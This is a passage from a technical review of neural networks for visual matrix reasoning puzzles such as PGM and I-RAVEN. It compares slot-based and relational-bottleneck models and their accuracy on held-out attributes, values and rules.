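Spratley and colleagues built the first matrix-puzzle model that learned to split pictures into objects without labels. They chose Attend-Infer-Repeat (AIR), which is older than slot attention, because many alternatives relied too heavily on colour to separate objects and did poorly on monochrome pictures. AIR places a window over one object, compresses the window's contents, redraws them and moves on to the next until it has accounted for the whole picture.

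The resulting model, Rel-AIR, encodes the contents of each window without its position or size. It then adds the position and size back, merges the objects into one vector per panel and looks for relations between the panels as Rel-Base does. AIR tends to find objects in an order that depends on their positions, so Spratley and colleagues shuffle them. Shuffling forces the later stages to use the recorded positions and prepares them for pictures with more objects than those in training.

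Rel-AIR scored 94.1% on the original RAVEN, slightly more than Rel-Base's 91.7%. Its advantage was much larger when the layout changed. After training on puzzles with two parts side by side, Rel-AIR solved 66.8% of the puzzles with one part above the other, compared with 32.7% for Rel-Base. A triangle looks the same inside its window in both layouts, so Rel-AIR's object encoder can process it the same way. Both networks score each answer separately, so the answer-set shortcut cannot explain the transfer.

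This test changes an attribute's values between training and evaluation. It does not measure how well Rel-AIR performs when attributes vary at random within a puzzle.

### Slots with a transformer

The Slot Transformer Scoring Network (STSN), by Mondal and colleagues, puts each answer choice in the empty cell and passes the slots of all nine panels to a transformer. For PGM, the sequence has 144 slots, each labelled with its panel's row and column. The transformer can compare any slot with any other and produces one score for the choice.

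STSN scored 98.2% on the neutral version of PGM, compared with SCL's earlier 88.9%, and 95.7% on I-RAVEN, compared with 95.0%. When Mondal and colleagues gave SCL the same training aids as STSN, it reached 95.5% on I-RAVEN, so the two are effectively tied there. STSN's lead on PGM fits the idea that slots help with overlapping objects. But slots aren't necessary for high accuracy on PGM, since the Multi-Layer Relation Network did almost as well without them.

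The table shows how changes to STSN affected its accuracy on I-RAVEN, in per cent. All these versions were trained without dropout, which had raised the full model's average accuracy by 2.3 points.

| Change | All layouts | One object | 3×3 grid | 2×2 grid inside a larger object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 97.8 | 84.7 | 89.6 |
| One slot per panel | 71.0 | 90.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| No context normalisation | 86.5 | 97.0 | 69.2 | 75.8 |
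| Four transformer layers instead of six | 88.6 | 96.4 | 74.4 | 79.2 |
| No flipped, rotated or brightened pictures | 90.3 | 96.1 | 80.8 | 85.2 |

Context normalisation rescales each feature by its average and spread within the puzzle. Using one slot per panel caused by far the largest fall, especially for panels with many objects, but it also cut the description of each panel from 288 numbers to 32. This loss of capacity may explain some of the fall. A single slot with 288 numbers would have tested that possibility.

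Mondal and colleagues also tested STSN on their own CLEVR-Matrices, whose three-dimensional objects had caused problems for SCL. The objects stand on a 3×3 grid. Shape, colour and size each follow one of two rules or a "null" rule, which presumably lets the attribute vary at random. If the generator picks the three options equally often, about 70% of the puzzles have at least one attribute under the null rule. Lighting and material also vary at random. The answer sets follow I-RAVEN's method.

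| Network | Logical rule on locations | Other rule on locations | Rule on the number of objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Layer Relation Network | 47.4 | 21.4 | 23.6 | 30.8 |
| SCL | 80.9 | 65.8 | 64.9 | 70.5 |
| STSN | 99.2 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

STSN's accuracy is so high that distracting attributes can have lowered it only slightly. It reached that accuracy after training on 48,000 puzzles, far fewer than PGM provides. It is unclear how much of the other networks' difficulty came from random variation in the lighting, material and null attributes and how much came from the three-dimensional pictures, because there is no version of the puzzles that keeps those attributes constant.

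### The relational bottleneck

STSN's transformer receives the full content of every slot, so it could still learn rules about particular shapes. A relational bottleneck prevents this. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) defines it as any mechanism that passes only relations between inputs to the later stages of a network.

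Take a row with the pattern ABA, such as circle, square, circle. Suppose an encoder represents a circle as (1, 0) and a square as (0, 1). The inner product of two circles is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and that of a circle and a square is 0. The comparisons form this matrix:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If every circle becomes a star, represented as (0.6, 0.8), and every square becomes a triangle, (0.8, −0.6), the matrix stays the same. A star compared with itself gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and a star compared with a triangle gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A network that receives only the matrix must therefore give the same answer for both rows, even if its training data contained no stars or triangles.

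The guarantee covers only the matrix, so accuracy on new shapes still depends on whether the encoder can tell them apart. If the encoder represented the triangle as (0.8, 0.6) instead, the triangle's inner product with the star would be 0.96, and the later stages would treat the two shapes as nearly identical.

### ESBN, CoRelNet and Abstractors

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) receives objects one at a time. For each object, it stores two vectors in a memory: the encoder's description of the object and a vector from a separate controller, which never receives the descriptions. When a new object arrives, ESBN compares its description with the stored ones and gives the controller a weighted average of the vectors the controller produced earlier. In the ABA row, the third object matches the first, so the controller gets back mainly what it stored at the first step.

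CoRelNet computes all the comparisons at once and passes the whole matrix to another network. The Abstractor uses the matrix in a modified form of transformer attention. Ordinary attention takes weighted averages of the objects' own features, whereas the Abstractor averages separate learned vectors, which can stand for each object's position but contain nothing about its appearance. If nearly all the weight falls on matching objects, the first and third objects in the ABA row both receive a blend of vectors 1 and 3, whatever their shapes.

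The Abstractor can also compute different vectors for the two sides of a comparison, which lets it represent "larger than" as well as "the same". It can make several comparisons in parallel, each with its own learned projection of the features. Webb, Frankland and colleagues point out that ESBN and CoRelNet, as originally proposed, can relate objects along only a single feature dimension.

Abstract Reasoning Tasks (ART) is a set of four problems that test whether a network can apply a rule to new shapes. The objects are 100 written characters. In the hardest condition, networks train on only five characters and are tested on the other 95. In this condition, ESBN generalised well on a task with patterns such as ABA, while the standard networks it was compared with did not. But ESBN received each character as a separate picture, so it did not have to find the objects.

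### Combining slots with the bottleneck

Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, put several characters in one picture and shifted each by up to five pixels at random. Their model, OCRA, extracts slots and gives each a feature vector *z* and a position vector *m*. For slots *k* and *j*, it computes

*r*ₖⱼ = (*Wz*ₖ · *Wz*ⱼ) *u* + *Vm*ₖ + *Vm*ⱼ

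where *W*, *V* and *u* are learned. The expression in brackets is a single number, and it is the only route by which the objects' appearance can reach the later stages. The position terms record which two places the comparison refers to. A transformer then looks for patterns among the comparisons, such as two rows that both follow ABA.

The position terms matter because slots come out in random order. When the same researchers gave slots to ESBN and CoRelNet, both models stayed near chance on most of the tasks. Neither model had information linking each comparison to its pair of positions.

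*Slot Abstractors* (Mondal, Cohen and Webb, 2024) replaced OCRA's comparison with several layers of an Abstractor. The relation vectors start as the slots' positions, and each layer updates them according to how well the slots' features match. The computing resources this needs grow with the square of the number of slots. OCRA's grow with the fourth power, because it creates a vector for every pair of slots and then compares all these vectors with one another. For PGM's 144 slots, OCRA needs about 20,000 vectors, and it ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor even with one puzzle at a time.

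### Comparing objects with look-up tables

The newest model, SLOT-DWN, replaces most of the arithmetic with look-up tables. In *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Say Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026) start from OCRA's pretrained slots and discard the empty ones. They sort the rest from top to bottom and left to right because each wire in the later stages needs an input with a consistent meaning.

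SLOT-DWN then converts each of a slot's 64 numbers into five bits, one for each of five thresholds. With thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the value 0.6 becomes 11100 and 0.4 becomes 11000, so similar values differ in few bits. For each pair of slots, 320 small tables compare the bits, one table per bit position. Each table takes one bit from each slot and has four entries, for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. A table with the entries 1, 0, 0, 1 outputs 1 when the bits match. All pairs share the same tables. Further layers of tables combine the results, and the score is the number of ones in the final output.

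Eren and colleagues call this a relational bottleneck, but it is weaker than an inner product. A table with the entries 0, 0, 1, 1 copies the first slot's bit, and the design does not rule this out, so object features could still reach the later layers.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on ART after training with five characters and testing with the other 95.

| Network | Same or different | Match a pair's relation | Complete a set of three | Complete a pattern such as ABA |
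|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Slots with CoRelNet | 50.5 | 49.8 | 26.8 | 43.5 |
| Slots with ESBN | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.6 | 50.3 |
| Slots with a transformer | 68.5 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| OCRA | 88.0 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| Slot Abstractor | 96.4 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 |
| SLOT-DWN | 98.6 | 88.5 | 84.4 | 91.5 |

The most informative comparison is between OCRA and the plain transformer, since both use the same pretrained slots. When training covered all 100 characters, both scored at least 97% on every task. When it covered five, OCRA scored 11 to 26 points higher. The bottleneck evidently matters most when the test objects are new.

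In ablations of the Slot Abstractor, accuracy on the set-of-three task fell from 95.2% to 43.9% when ordinary attention replaced relational attention, but only to 89.1% when a fixed 4×4 grid of patches replaced the slots. The characters are arranged in neat rows, so a fixed grid may separate them well enough. On the task of matching a pair's relation, though, accuracy without slots fell to chance.

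Say Eren and colleagues leave the Slot Abstractor out of their ART comparison, although it beats SLOT-DWN on three of the four tasks. SLOT-DWN's advantage over OCRA is clearest with even fewer training characters. With only two, SLOT-DWN scored 85.3% on the same-or-different task and OCRA scored 66.5%.

The bottleneck seems to reduce accuracy somewhat when the test objects are familiar or the rule does not depend on similarity. The Slot Abstractor scored 91.5% on neutral PGM, below STSN's 98.2%. On tasks about spatial relations with 500 training examples each, the plain transformer with slots averaged 94.1% and OCRA 89.3%. But when Mondal, Cohen and Webb used only a fifth of PGM's training puzzles, the Slot Abstractor scored 71.3% and STSN 53.4%.

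### When only one attribute matters

ART is an easy setting for a relational bottleneck because two characters are either identical or different. In a matrix puzzle, two objects can have the same shape but different colours, and an inner product of whole objects adds their similarities in shape and colour into a single number.

If the first two numbers of a vector stand for circle and square, and the last two for red and blue, a red circle is (1, 0, 1, 0). In a row with a red circle, a red square and a blue circle, the shapes follow the pattern ABA and the colours are random.

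| Objects compared | Whole objects | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle and red square | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle and blue circle | 1 | 1 |
| Red square and blue circle | 0 | 0 |

The whole-object comparison gives the first two pairs the same score even though only the second pair has the same shape, and this loses the ABA pattern. The bottleneck makes the problem worse because the later stages have no access to the objects and cannot recover which attribute matched.

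OCRA's matrix *W* partly solves this problem, because training can set its weights on colour to zero, which turns the whole-object comparison into a comparison of shape. But *W* stays the same for every puzzle, so it cannot filter out attributes whose relevance changes between puzzles, as in PGM. ESBN and CoRelNet have the same limitation, since their encoders can only learn one fixed mixture of attributes to compare.

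The Slot Abstractor can learn one comparison for shape and another for colour, and its later layers can give more weight to the comparison for whichever attribute follows a rule. Its 91.5% accuracy on neutral PGM is the best evidence that a model with a bottleneck can find the relevant attribute in each puzzle. Mondal and colleagues did not test it on PGM without distracting attributes, so it is unclear how many of its remaining errors those attributes cause.

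SLOT-DWN compares 64 features separately, so it avoids adding shape and colour together if the slots store them in different features. The slots seem to separate some attributes this way. When Say Eren and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell, from the slots' bits alone, which attribute followed the rule in a matrix puzzle, it was right for 98.0% of the rules about shade and 97.4% about size, but only 64.8% about rotation and 57.0% about shape.

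A bottleneck may itself encourage an encoder to separate attributes. Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, trained two networks to judge how similar two pictures were in size and brightness. The network with a bottleneck, which computed its answer from the distance between two vectors, learned separate directions for size and brightness, while the other network did not. In a second experiment, the inputs had two features with 30 possible values each, and training used only 30 of the 900 combinations. The network with the bottleneck was almost perfect on the rest. But both attributes counted towards the right answer, so these experiments do not test whether a network can ignore one.

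### Tests with irrelevant variation

Few experiments on these models deliberately vary an irrelevant attribute. Vaishnav and Serre found that shifting the objects slightly or adding visual noise considerably lowered ESBN's accuracy, even though neither affects the rule. This would be expected of a model that compares whole pictures. Webb and colleagues included random shifts in their version of ART for this reason. OCRA's separate position vectors should keep the shifts out of the comparison, but Webb and colleagues did not report OCRA's accuracy without the shifts.

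Campbell, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Relational Constraints on Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases Towards Abstract Geometric Regularity*, used a task with six quadrilaterals, five of which have the same shape while the sixth has a displaced corner. All six vary in size and rotation, and the network must pick the odd one out using a 6×6 matrix of similarities. In Campbell and Cohen's version, a relational network made more mistakes on less regular shapes, as people do. One of the training methods in the 2023 study rewards the encoder for matching distances between geometric features. If those features are properties such as parallel sides and right angles, which do not depend on size or rotation, then the training teaches the network to ignore size and rotation.

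In a task by Say Eren and colleagues, the network has to find which of three panels has the odd orientation. The objects also vary in size, position or type. The easy version has one object in each panel and the hard version has two. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with chance at 33%. The GAMR network moves its attention around the picture and has neither slots nor a bottleneck.

| Network | Easy, 1,000 training examples | Easy, 100 | Hard, 1,000 | Hard, 100 |
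|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMR | 97.6 | 79.2 | 89.0 | 82.3 |
| OCRA | 90.7 | 56.5 | 93.7 | 43.5 |
| Slot Abstractor | 92.5 | 34.8 | 93.6 | 34.0 |
| SLOT-DWN | 97.9 | 92.6 | 93.9 | 77.5 |

Every model learned to ignore most of the irrelevant variation from 1,000 examples. With only 100, SLOT-DWN did well but the Slot Abstractor learned almost nothing, so the models differ on this task mainly in how much data they need. A version of the task with constant size, position and type would show whether the irrelevant attributes cause that difference.

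The easy version also has a possible shortcut. The two matching objects always appear in their default orientation, so a network can learn to pick the rotated object without comparing the panels. A fairer test would give the matching objects a new shared angle in each problem.

In another experiment by the same group, each panel of a matrix puzzle contains one object, and between one and three rules apply. SLOT-DWN's accuracy fell from 94.4% with one rule to 80.3% with three, and the Slot Abstractor's fell from 99.5% to 88.3%. Attributes without a rule stay constant along the rule's direction, so these drops reflect difficulty combining rules more than distraction. Say Eren and colleagues suspect that comparing matching bits in pairs makes it hard for SLOT-DWN to combine rules on different attributes.

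### Segmentation, pretraining and computing costs

An object-centric model can fail while splitting a picture into objects, before it compares them. STSN is trained both to redraw the panels and to choose the right answer. When Mondal and colleagues cut the weight on redrawing from 1,000 to 100, several objects often ended up in one slot, and accuracy on I-RAVEN fell from 95.7% to 90.1%. At a weight of 1, the slots no longer captured the picture's content, and accuracy was 74.2%.

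The designer also has to choose the number of slots in advance. Objects must share slots if there are too few, and empty slots can add noise if there are too many. SLOT-DWN's accuracy at matching a pair's relation fell from 88.5% to 72.5% when it kept the empty slots. Even with them discarded, the model is not fully flexible, because once it is trained, its tables require the same number of objects in every problem.

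The small training sets in ART leave out most of the data the models learn from. OCRA needs only 40 problems to learn the same-or-different task with five characters, but its slots had already been trained on 180,000 pictures of other characters. Without this pretraining, its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 58.7% at matching a pair's relation and from 92.8% to 53.5% at completing patterns. Webb and colleagues argue that people also bring a lifetime of visual experience to such tasks. That is a reasonable defence of pretraining, but the results show only that OCRA can learn rules from few examples after extensive visual training.

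SLOT-DWN's reductions are similarly limited to the reasoning stage. Say Eren and colleagues report that it has up to 52% fewer trainable parameters than OCRA. On the same-or-different task, SLOT-DWN's reasoning takes 0.2 million arithmetic operations, compared with OCRA's 58 million. But both models first use about 10,800 million operations to extract the slots, so the total falls by only about 0.5%.

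Photographs are harder to split into objects than drawings, because the boundaries are less consistent. Mondal, Cohen and Webb tested their Slot Abstractor on V-PROM, a set of matrix puzzles made from photographs. They applied slot attention to the features of a large pretrained vision transformer instead of training an image network from scratch. The Slot Abstractor scored 67.7%, compared with 51.2% for the best earlier model. The pretrained features may account for part of this gain.

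## Tests on held-out attributes, values and rules

A network that uses the context panels can still learn something narrower than the intended rule. PGM has ten shades of grey, which form only 120 strictly increasing sequences of three. A network could memorise these sequences without learning what "darker" means. It would do well on ordinary test puzzles, and a corrected answer set such as I-RAVEN's would not reveal this problem, because the network does use the context to choose its answer.

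A held-out regime, in which some values, attributes or combinations of rules appear only in the test puzzles, can expose shortcut learning. Training on one RAVEN layout and testing on another, as Rel-AIR did, is a different kind of test because the rules and attributes stay the same.

### PGM's eight regimes

Barrett and colleagues defined eight regimes for PGM, seven of which have held-out material. A triple combines a relation, an object and an attribute, such as a progression in the size of shapes.

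| Regime | Training puzzles | Test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Any of the 29 triples | Any of the 29 triples |
| Interpolation | Every second size and shade | The sizes and shades in between |
| Extrapolation | Lower half of the sizes and shades | Upper half |
| Held-out shape colour | No rule on the colour of shapes | At least one such rule |
| Held-out line type | No rule on the type of lines | At least one such rule |
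| Held-out triples | 22 triples | At least one of the other seven |
| Held-out pairs of triples | 360 of the 400 possible pairs | At least one of the other 40 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 16 of the 20 possible pairs | The other four |

If the ten sizes are numbered 0 to 9, a network in the interpolation regime might train on the progression 2, 4, 8 and be tested on 3, 5, 9. In the extrapolation regime, it might train on 0, 2, 3 and be tested on 6, 7, 9. Every puzzle in these two regimes has a rule on size or colour, so every test puzzle includes new values. Memorising the progressions is also easier than in the neutral regime, since five values form only ten rising sequences of three.

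The held-out attribute regimes use familiar values but apply the rule to a different attribute. A network might learn progressions in line colour and shape size, and then have to recognise one in shape colour. In the two regimes with held-out pairs, the network has trained on each part of the pair but never on both together.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of WReN trained with and without rule labels. Validation puzzles follow the same restrictions as the training puzzles. Barrett and colleagues warn that the test sets may differ in difficulty, so the gap between validation and test is more informative than the test score alone.

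| Regime | Validation | Test | Validation, with labels | Test, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0 | 62.6 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Interpolation | 79.0 | 64.4 | 92.3 | 67.4 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7 | 27.2 | 73.4 | 51.7 |
| Held-out pairs of triples | 63.9 | 41.9 | 74.5 | 56.3 |
| Held-out triples | 63.4 | 19.0 | 80.0 | 20.1 |
| Held-out line type | 59.5 | 14.4 | 78.1 | 16.4 |
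| Held-out shape colour | 59.1 | 12.5 | 85.2 | 13.0 |
| Extrapolation | 69.3 | 17.2 | 93.6 | 15.5 |

WReN partly handled in-between values and new pairs of familiar rules. In the last four regimes, it did little or no better than chance. Even the scores near 20% may partly reflect cues in the answer choices, since a context-blind ResNet, which saw only those choices, reached 22.4% on the neutral regime.

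Rule labels improved accuracy on new combinations, from 27.2% to 51.7% on held-out attribute pairs and from 41.9% to 56.3% on held-out pairs of triples. In the extrapolation regime, they raised validation accuracy by 24 points but slightly lowered test accuracy. The scores collected in Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey show the same pattern for two other networks. With labels, MXGNet went from 33.6% to 69.3% on attribute pairs and SCL from 40.8% to 79.6%, while neither changed by more than 2.5 points on extrapolation.

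This makes sense given what the labels contain. When a puzzle has rules on two attributes, its label marks both, which encourages the network to detect each one separately. For a new pair, the network then only needs to make two detections it has already learned. But the labels give no information about sizes and shades missing from the training data.

### High neutral scores, low extrapolation scores

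Later networks almost solved the neutral regime but made little progress on extrapolation. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, without rule labels.

| Network | Neutral | Interpolation | Held-out shape colour | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WReN | 62.6 | 64.4 | 12.5 | 17.2 |
| Rel-Base | 85.5 | Not reported | Not reported | 22.1 |
| Slot Abstractor | 91.5 | 91.6 | 14.3 | 39.3 |
| MRNet | 93.4 | 68.1 | 16.9 | 19.2 |
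| Multi-Layer Relation Network (MLRN) | 98.0 | 57.8 | Not reported | 14.9 |
| STSN | 98.2 | 78.5 | Not reported | 20.4 |

STSN's error rate on the neutral regime was 95% lower than WReN's, but its accuracy on extrapolation was only 3.2 points higher. NCD, which trains without the correct answers, scored 47.6% on the neutral regime. Its 24.9% on extrapolation was higher than that of any other network in the table except the Slot Abstractor.

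MLRN has the widest gap between its neutral and extrapolation scores, 83.1 points, and is the only network in the table that did worse than WReN on both interpolation and extrapolation. Jahrens and Martinetz (2020) built it by extending WReN, as described in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*. WReN adds up the results of all its pairwise comparisons at once, whereas MLRN adds them up separately for each panel, which gives each panel a new description that includes its relations to the others. MLRN then compares the new descriptions in the same way, for three rounds in all.

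Much of the improvement on the neutral regime came from better training, not from the extra rounds of comparisons. When Jahrens and Martinetz replaced WReN's dropout with a penalty on large weights, its accuracy rose from 62.6% to 82.3%. When they also changed the optimisation method, a network with a single round of comparisons reached 94.1%. The puzzles still contained their distracting attributes, so pairwise comparison can't have been the main reason the original WReN struggled with them.

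MLRN also encodes the shade of each pixel in an unusual way. It replaces the shade *x*, a number between −1 and 1, with 20 numbers:

*e*ⱼ = exp( −(*x* − *c*ⱼ)² / 2*σ*² )

The centres *c*ⱼ are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, and *σ* is 0.28. Each number is close to 1 when the shade is near its centre and close to 0 when the shade is far from it. This encoding helps the network preserve differences in colour and raised the accuracy of a three-round version from 84.3% to 96.4%.

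The same encoding may hurt extrapolation. A shade of −0.5 produces a value of only 0.002 for a centre at 0.5, so training on one half of the shades would barely adjust the weights that process the other half. Jahrens and Martinetz suggest a broader explanation, that the layers that encode the pictures may be overfitting. They also tuned MLRN only for the neutral regime.

Many networks have no held-out scores. The survey by Małkiński and Mańdziuk lists 32 combinations of network and training method with results on PGM. Of these, 15 have results only for the neutral regime, and just nine, which cover four networks, have results for all eight regimes. One reason is the amount of computation required, because each regime has 1.42 million puzzles. *Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning* (2025) still uses only the neutral regime for training and evaluation on PGM. The held-out scores that exist often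 come from a single trained network, as with STSN and the Slot Abstractor.

### When training makes an attribute irrelevant

Scores on held-out shape colour stay near chance even for networks that do well elsewhere. With rule labels, SCL reached 98.3% on the validation puzzles but 12.6% on the test puzzles.

The colour of shapes appears in the training puzzles, but only as an attribute without a rule. Training therefore encourages a network to ignore it, as it should ignore a distracting attribute, but the test answers then depend on it. A network that fails in this regime has not transferred the rule, but it may also have learned too well to ignore the colour of shapes. Barrett and colleagues expect that a person who could apply XOR to the colour of lines would almost certainly manage it with shapes. They give no human results for the regime, and people have not had the network's training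 on a million puzzles in which the colour of shapes never mattered.

The network's image encoder might stop recording the colour of shapes, or its later layers might ignore the colours it records. The Slot Abstractor's result suggests the problem is in the later layers. Mondal and colleagues trained its slots to redraw pictures from the neutral regime and then froze them, so training on the puzzles could not remove colour from the slots, but the Slot Abstractor still scored only 14.3%.

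### Held-out attributes in I-RAVEN

Małkiński and Mańdziuk, in *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*, a paper for the IJCAI conference of 2025, created held-out tests with 42,000 training puzzles instead of 1.2 million. In each of A-I-RAVEN's ten regimes, one or two attributes follow a fixed rule *r*\* in training and validation, and one of the other three rules in the test:

training rules = {*r*\*}, test rules = {constant, progression, arithmetic, distribute three} − {*r*\*}

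In the four primary regimes, the fixed rule is "constant" and the held-out attribute is colour, size, type or position, with number counted as part of position. Three more regimes hold out two attributes. The last three hold out colour but replace "constant" with one of the other rules during training.

This design avoids the problem with PGM's held-out shape colour. The held-out attribute still matters in training, because a choice that breaks the constant rule is wrong. A network therefore can't discard the attribute, and it only needs to transfer a rule it has already learned for other attributes.

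Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained each of 13 existing networks three times, with rule labels and the same settings. The table gives the average test accuracy in per cent for five of them. DRNet processes the pictures in two parallel streams, one of which uses a vision transformer.

| Network | I-RAVEN | Colour | Position | Size | Type | Colour and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCL | 83.4 | 65.1 | 76.7 | 65.6 | 49.5 | 32.0 |
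| DRNet | 90.9 | 70.0 | 77.5 | 54.3 | 44.3 | 29.5 |
| Rel-Base | 89.6 | 67.4 | 76.6 | 51.1 | 44.1 | 29.7 |
| MRNet | 86.7 | 33.6 | 62.6 | 20.6 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
| CoPINet | 43.2 | 32.5 | 41.3 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 17.2 |

SCL had the highest average over the ten regimes, 56.3%, followed by DRNet with 54.8% and Rel-Base with 54.1%. SCL has about 0.6 million parameters here and DRNet has 24.7 million, so size does not explain the ranking. STSN did poorly, but it also scored only 59.0% on ordinary I-RAVEN, compared with 95.7% in its own paper. The shared settings included no data augmentation or tuning for individual networks, so STSN's result is weak evidence about its ability to generalise.

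Some of these scores are less impressive than they look because of how I-RAVEN's answer sets are built. Each attribute that a network predicts correctly halves the remaining choices, so a network that solves every familiar attribute and guesses the held-out one would score 50% on puzzles with a single object. With two held-out attributes, it would score 25%. These figures differ somewhat for other layouts, but they are a better baseline than the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

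By this standard, none of the networks shows clear transfer to type, where the best score is 49.5%. SCL's 65.6% on size and DRNet's 70.0% on colour suggest some transfer. On colour and type together, the best score is only seven points above the baseline. MRNet scores about 20% on size and type, far below 50%. It may have learned that these attributes never change within a row, which would lead it to reject the correct answer.

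The scores on position are high partly because position can vary only in the three grid layouts, and Małkiński and Mańdziuk report almost perfect results in the other four. If SCL solved every puzzle in those four, its overall average of 76.7% would imply an average of about 46% on the grid layouts.

Validation scores confirm that the networks had learned their training puzzles. When type was held out, SCL reached 95.9% on validation puzzles, 46 points above its test score. For colour, SCL generalised better when the training rule was a progression (75.6%) than when it was "constant" (65.1%). To learn a progression, a network must represent which colour is darker, and this could help it with other rules. But the test after progression training also includes the constant rule, which may be easier.

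I-RAVEN-Mesh tests whether a network can reuse what it has learned after some new training. It adds a pattern of 1 to 12 lines to each I-RAVEN panel, and a rule governs the number or position of the lines. At least one wrong choice differs from the correct one only in its lines.

With 1/64 of the training puzzles, about 656, DRNet scored 26.1% when trained from scratch and 76.7% when pretrained on I-RAVEN. Pretraining raised SCL's score from 38.8% to 73.6%. Some of the gain must come from already being able to solve the shapes. But a network that did not use the lines would have to guess between at least two choices and could not average more than 50%, so both networks must have learned to use the lines from very few examples. Pretraining lowered MRNet's score, however, from 51.1% to 39.0%, and MRNet still did worse with it when all 42,000 puzzles were available.

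### A narrow rule or a limited encoder?

Failure on held-out puzzles has two possible explanations. The network may have learned a rule tied to particular attributes or values rather than an abstract one. Or the rule may be general, but the image encoder can't represent values outside its training range and so passes on the wrong information. Barrett and colleagues suggest the second explanation for WReN's failure at extrapolation, since those puzzles have the same abstract structure as the interpolation puzzles.

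One way to tell these apart is to remove the encoder. Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues did this in *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (2024) by giving their networks the attribute values directly. Using I-RAVEN puzzles with a single object, they left one pairing of rule and attribute, such as a progression on colour, out of training and tested the networks on it.

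Their baseline, which had a separate network for each attribute, scored 97.6% on ordinary puzzles but between 14.8% and 75.0% on the unseen pairings. It had no encoder, so an encoder can't have caused the drop. The baseline couldn't apply its progression rule for size to colour because the rule belonged to a different network.

Their own model, Learn-VRF, uses the same rules for every attribute and scored between 98.8% and 100%. It represents values as vectors that it can combine in a way that adds or subtracts the values. A progression then becomes

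third value = second value + (second value − first value)

so a row that starts with 3 and 5 continues with 7. Training determines which panels enter the formula. Nothing in the formula refers to size or colour, and a progression learned on one works on the other. The operations of adding and subtracting are built in, though, so the experiment does not show that a network would discover them by itself.

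*A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Li, 2025) used a harder test that leaves a rule out of training. Li described I-RAVEN puzzles as text and trained a transformer on only those without a progression rule. It scored 92.6% on the rules it had trained on and 47.0% on progression. When Li also left out arithmetic, it scored 31.5% on the omitted rules. CoPINet, which works from images, fell from 58.5% to 30.3% when Li left out one rule.

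The transformer received its values as text, so it also failed on the rule. But the test requires more than transfer, because nothing in the training data indicates that progressions are allowed. The 47.0% score is also ambiguous. If the test puzzles had familiar rules on some attributes, the transformer could have scored close to 50% by solving those attributes and guessing the others.

Neither experiment tests values outside the training range. Webb, Dulberg and colleagues tested such values in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (2020), using simpler puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to D". Each picture shows a green square that varies in size, brightness and position, with 42 levels for each. Only one attribute changes within a problem, so there are no distracting attributes. They divided the range into six regions and trained only on the first, which has small,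 dim squares in the upper left.

Their main change to the network was to rescale each feature within a problem:

*z*′ = *γ* (*z* − *μ*) / *σ* + *β*

where *μ* and *σ* are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the four pictures, and *γ* and *β* are learned. If a feature records size, the sizes 1, 3, 4, 6 and the sizes 21, 23, 24, 26 give the same result, because the differences between them are the same. The later layers then receive familiar numbers even when the squares are much larger. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and chance is 14.3%.

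| Network | Region 1 (training) | Region 2 | Region 4 | Region 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without rescaling | 94.8 | 23.9 | 19.1 | 16.7 |
| With rescaling | 99.1 | 77.0 | 72.5 | 61.6 |

The encoder was trained only on squares from the first region, so an ordinary image encoder can represent new values well enough for a rule to work. This weakens the second explanation as a general claim. It does not show that the encoder in the unscaled network was equally good, because Webb and colleagues trained the encoder and later layers together, and the rescaling changed what the encoder learned. They found that, with rescaling, the encoder's representations came to mirror the regular spacing of the attributes.

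In *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture* (2025), an encoder struggled with new combinations of attribute values when each value had its own random vector, but it generalised better than an earlier model when similar values had similar vectors. For language models, *I-RAVEN-X* (2025) widens the range of values from ten to 1,000.

On PGM, STSN provides the most useful evidence against a purely visual explanation. For the extrapolation regime, Mondal and colleagues also trained its encoder to redraw pictures from the neutral regime, which contain all the sizes and shades. Only the transformer that does the reasoning was limited to the lower half of these values. STSN still scored only 20.4%, so the main problem can't be that the encoder hasn't seen the new values. STSN also rescales its features within each puzzle, but this may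 help less on PGM because the rescaling averages over many shapes and lines, including those that follow no rule.

The Slot Abstractor, whose encoder had the same advantage, reached 39.3%. Its relational bottleneck should make a rule less dependent on particular values, but it doesn't remove the dependence completely. If a slot stored size as a single number, an inner product would give 3 for sizes 1 and 3 but 48 for sizes 6 and 8, although both pairs differ by two.

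The evidence therefore favours the view that narrow rules explain failures on held-out attributes, where the values are familiar. In extrapolation, the encoder and the rule may both contribute to failure, probably to different degrees in different networks. The encoders in WReN and MLRN were trained only on the restricted values, so either the encoder or the rule could explain their low scores. Replacing the pictures in PGM's extrapolation regime with a list of attribute values would separate the two, because any remaining failure would come from the rule.

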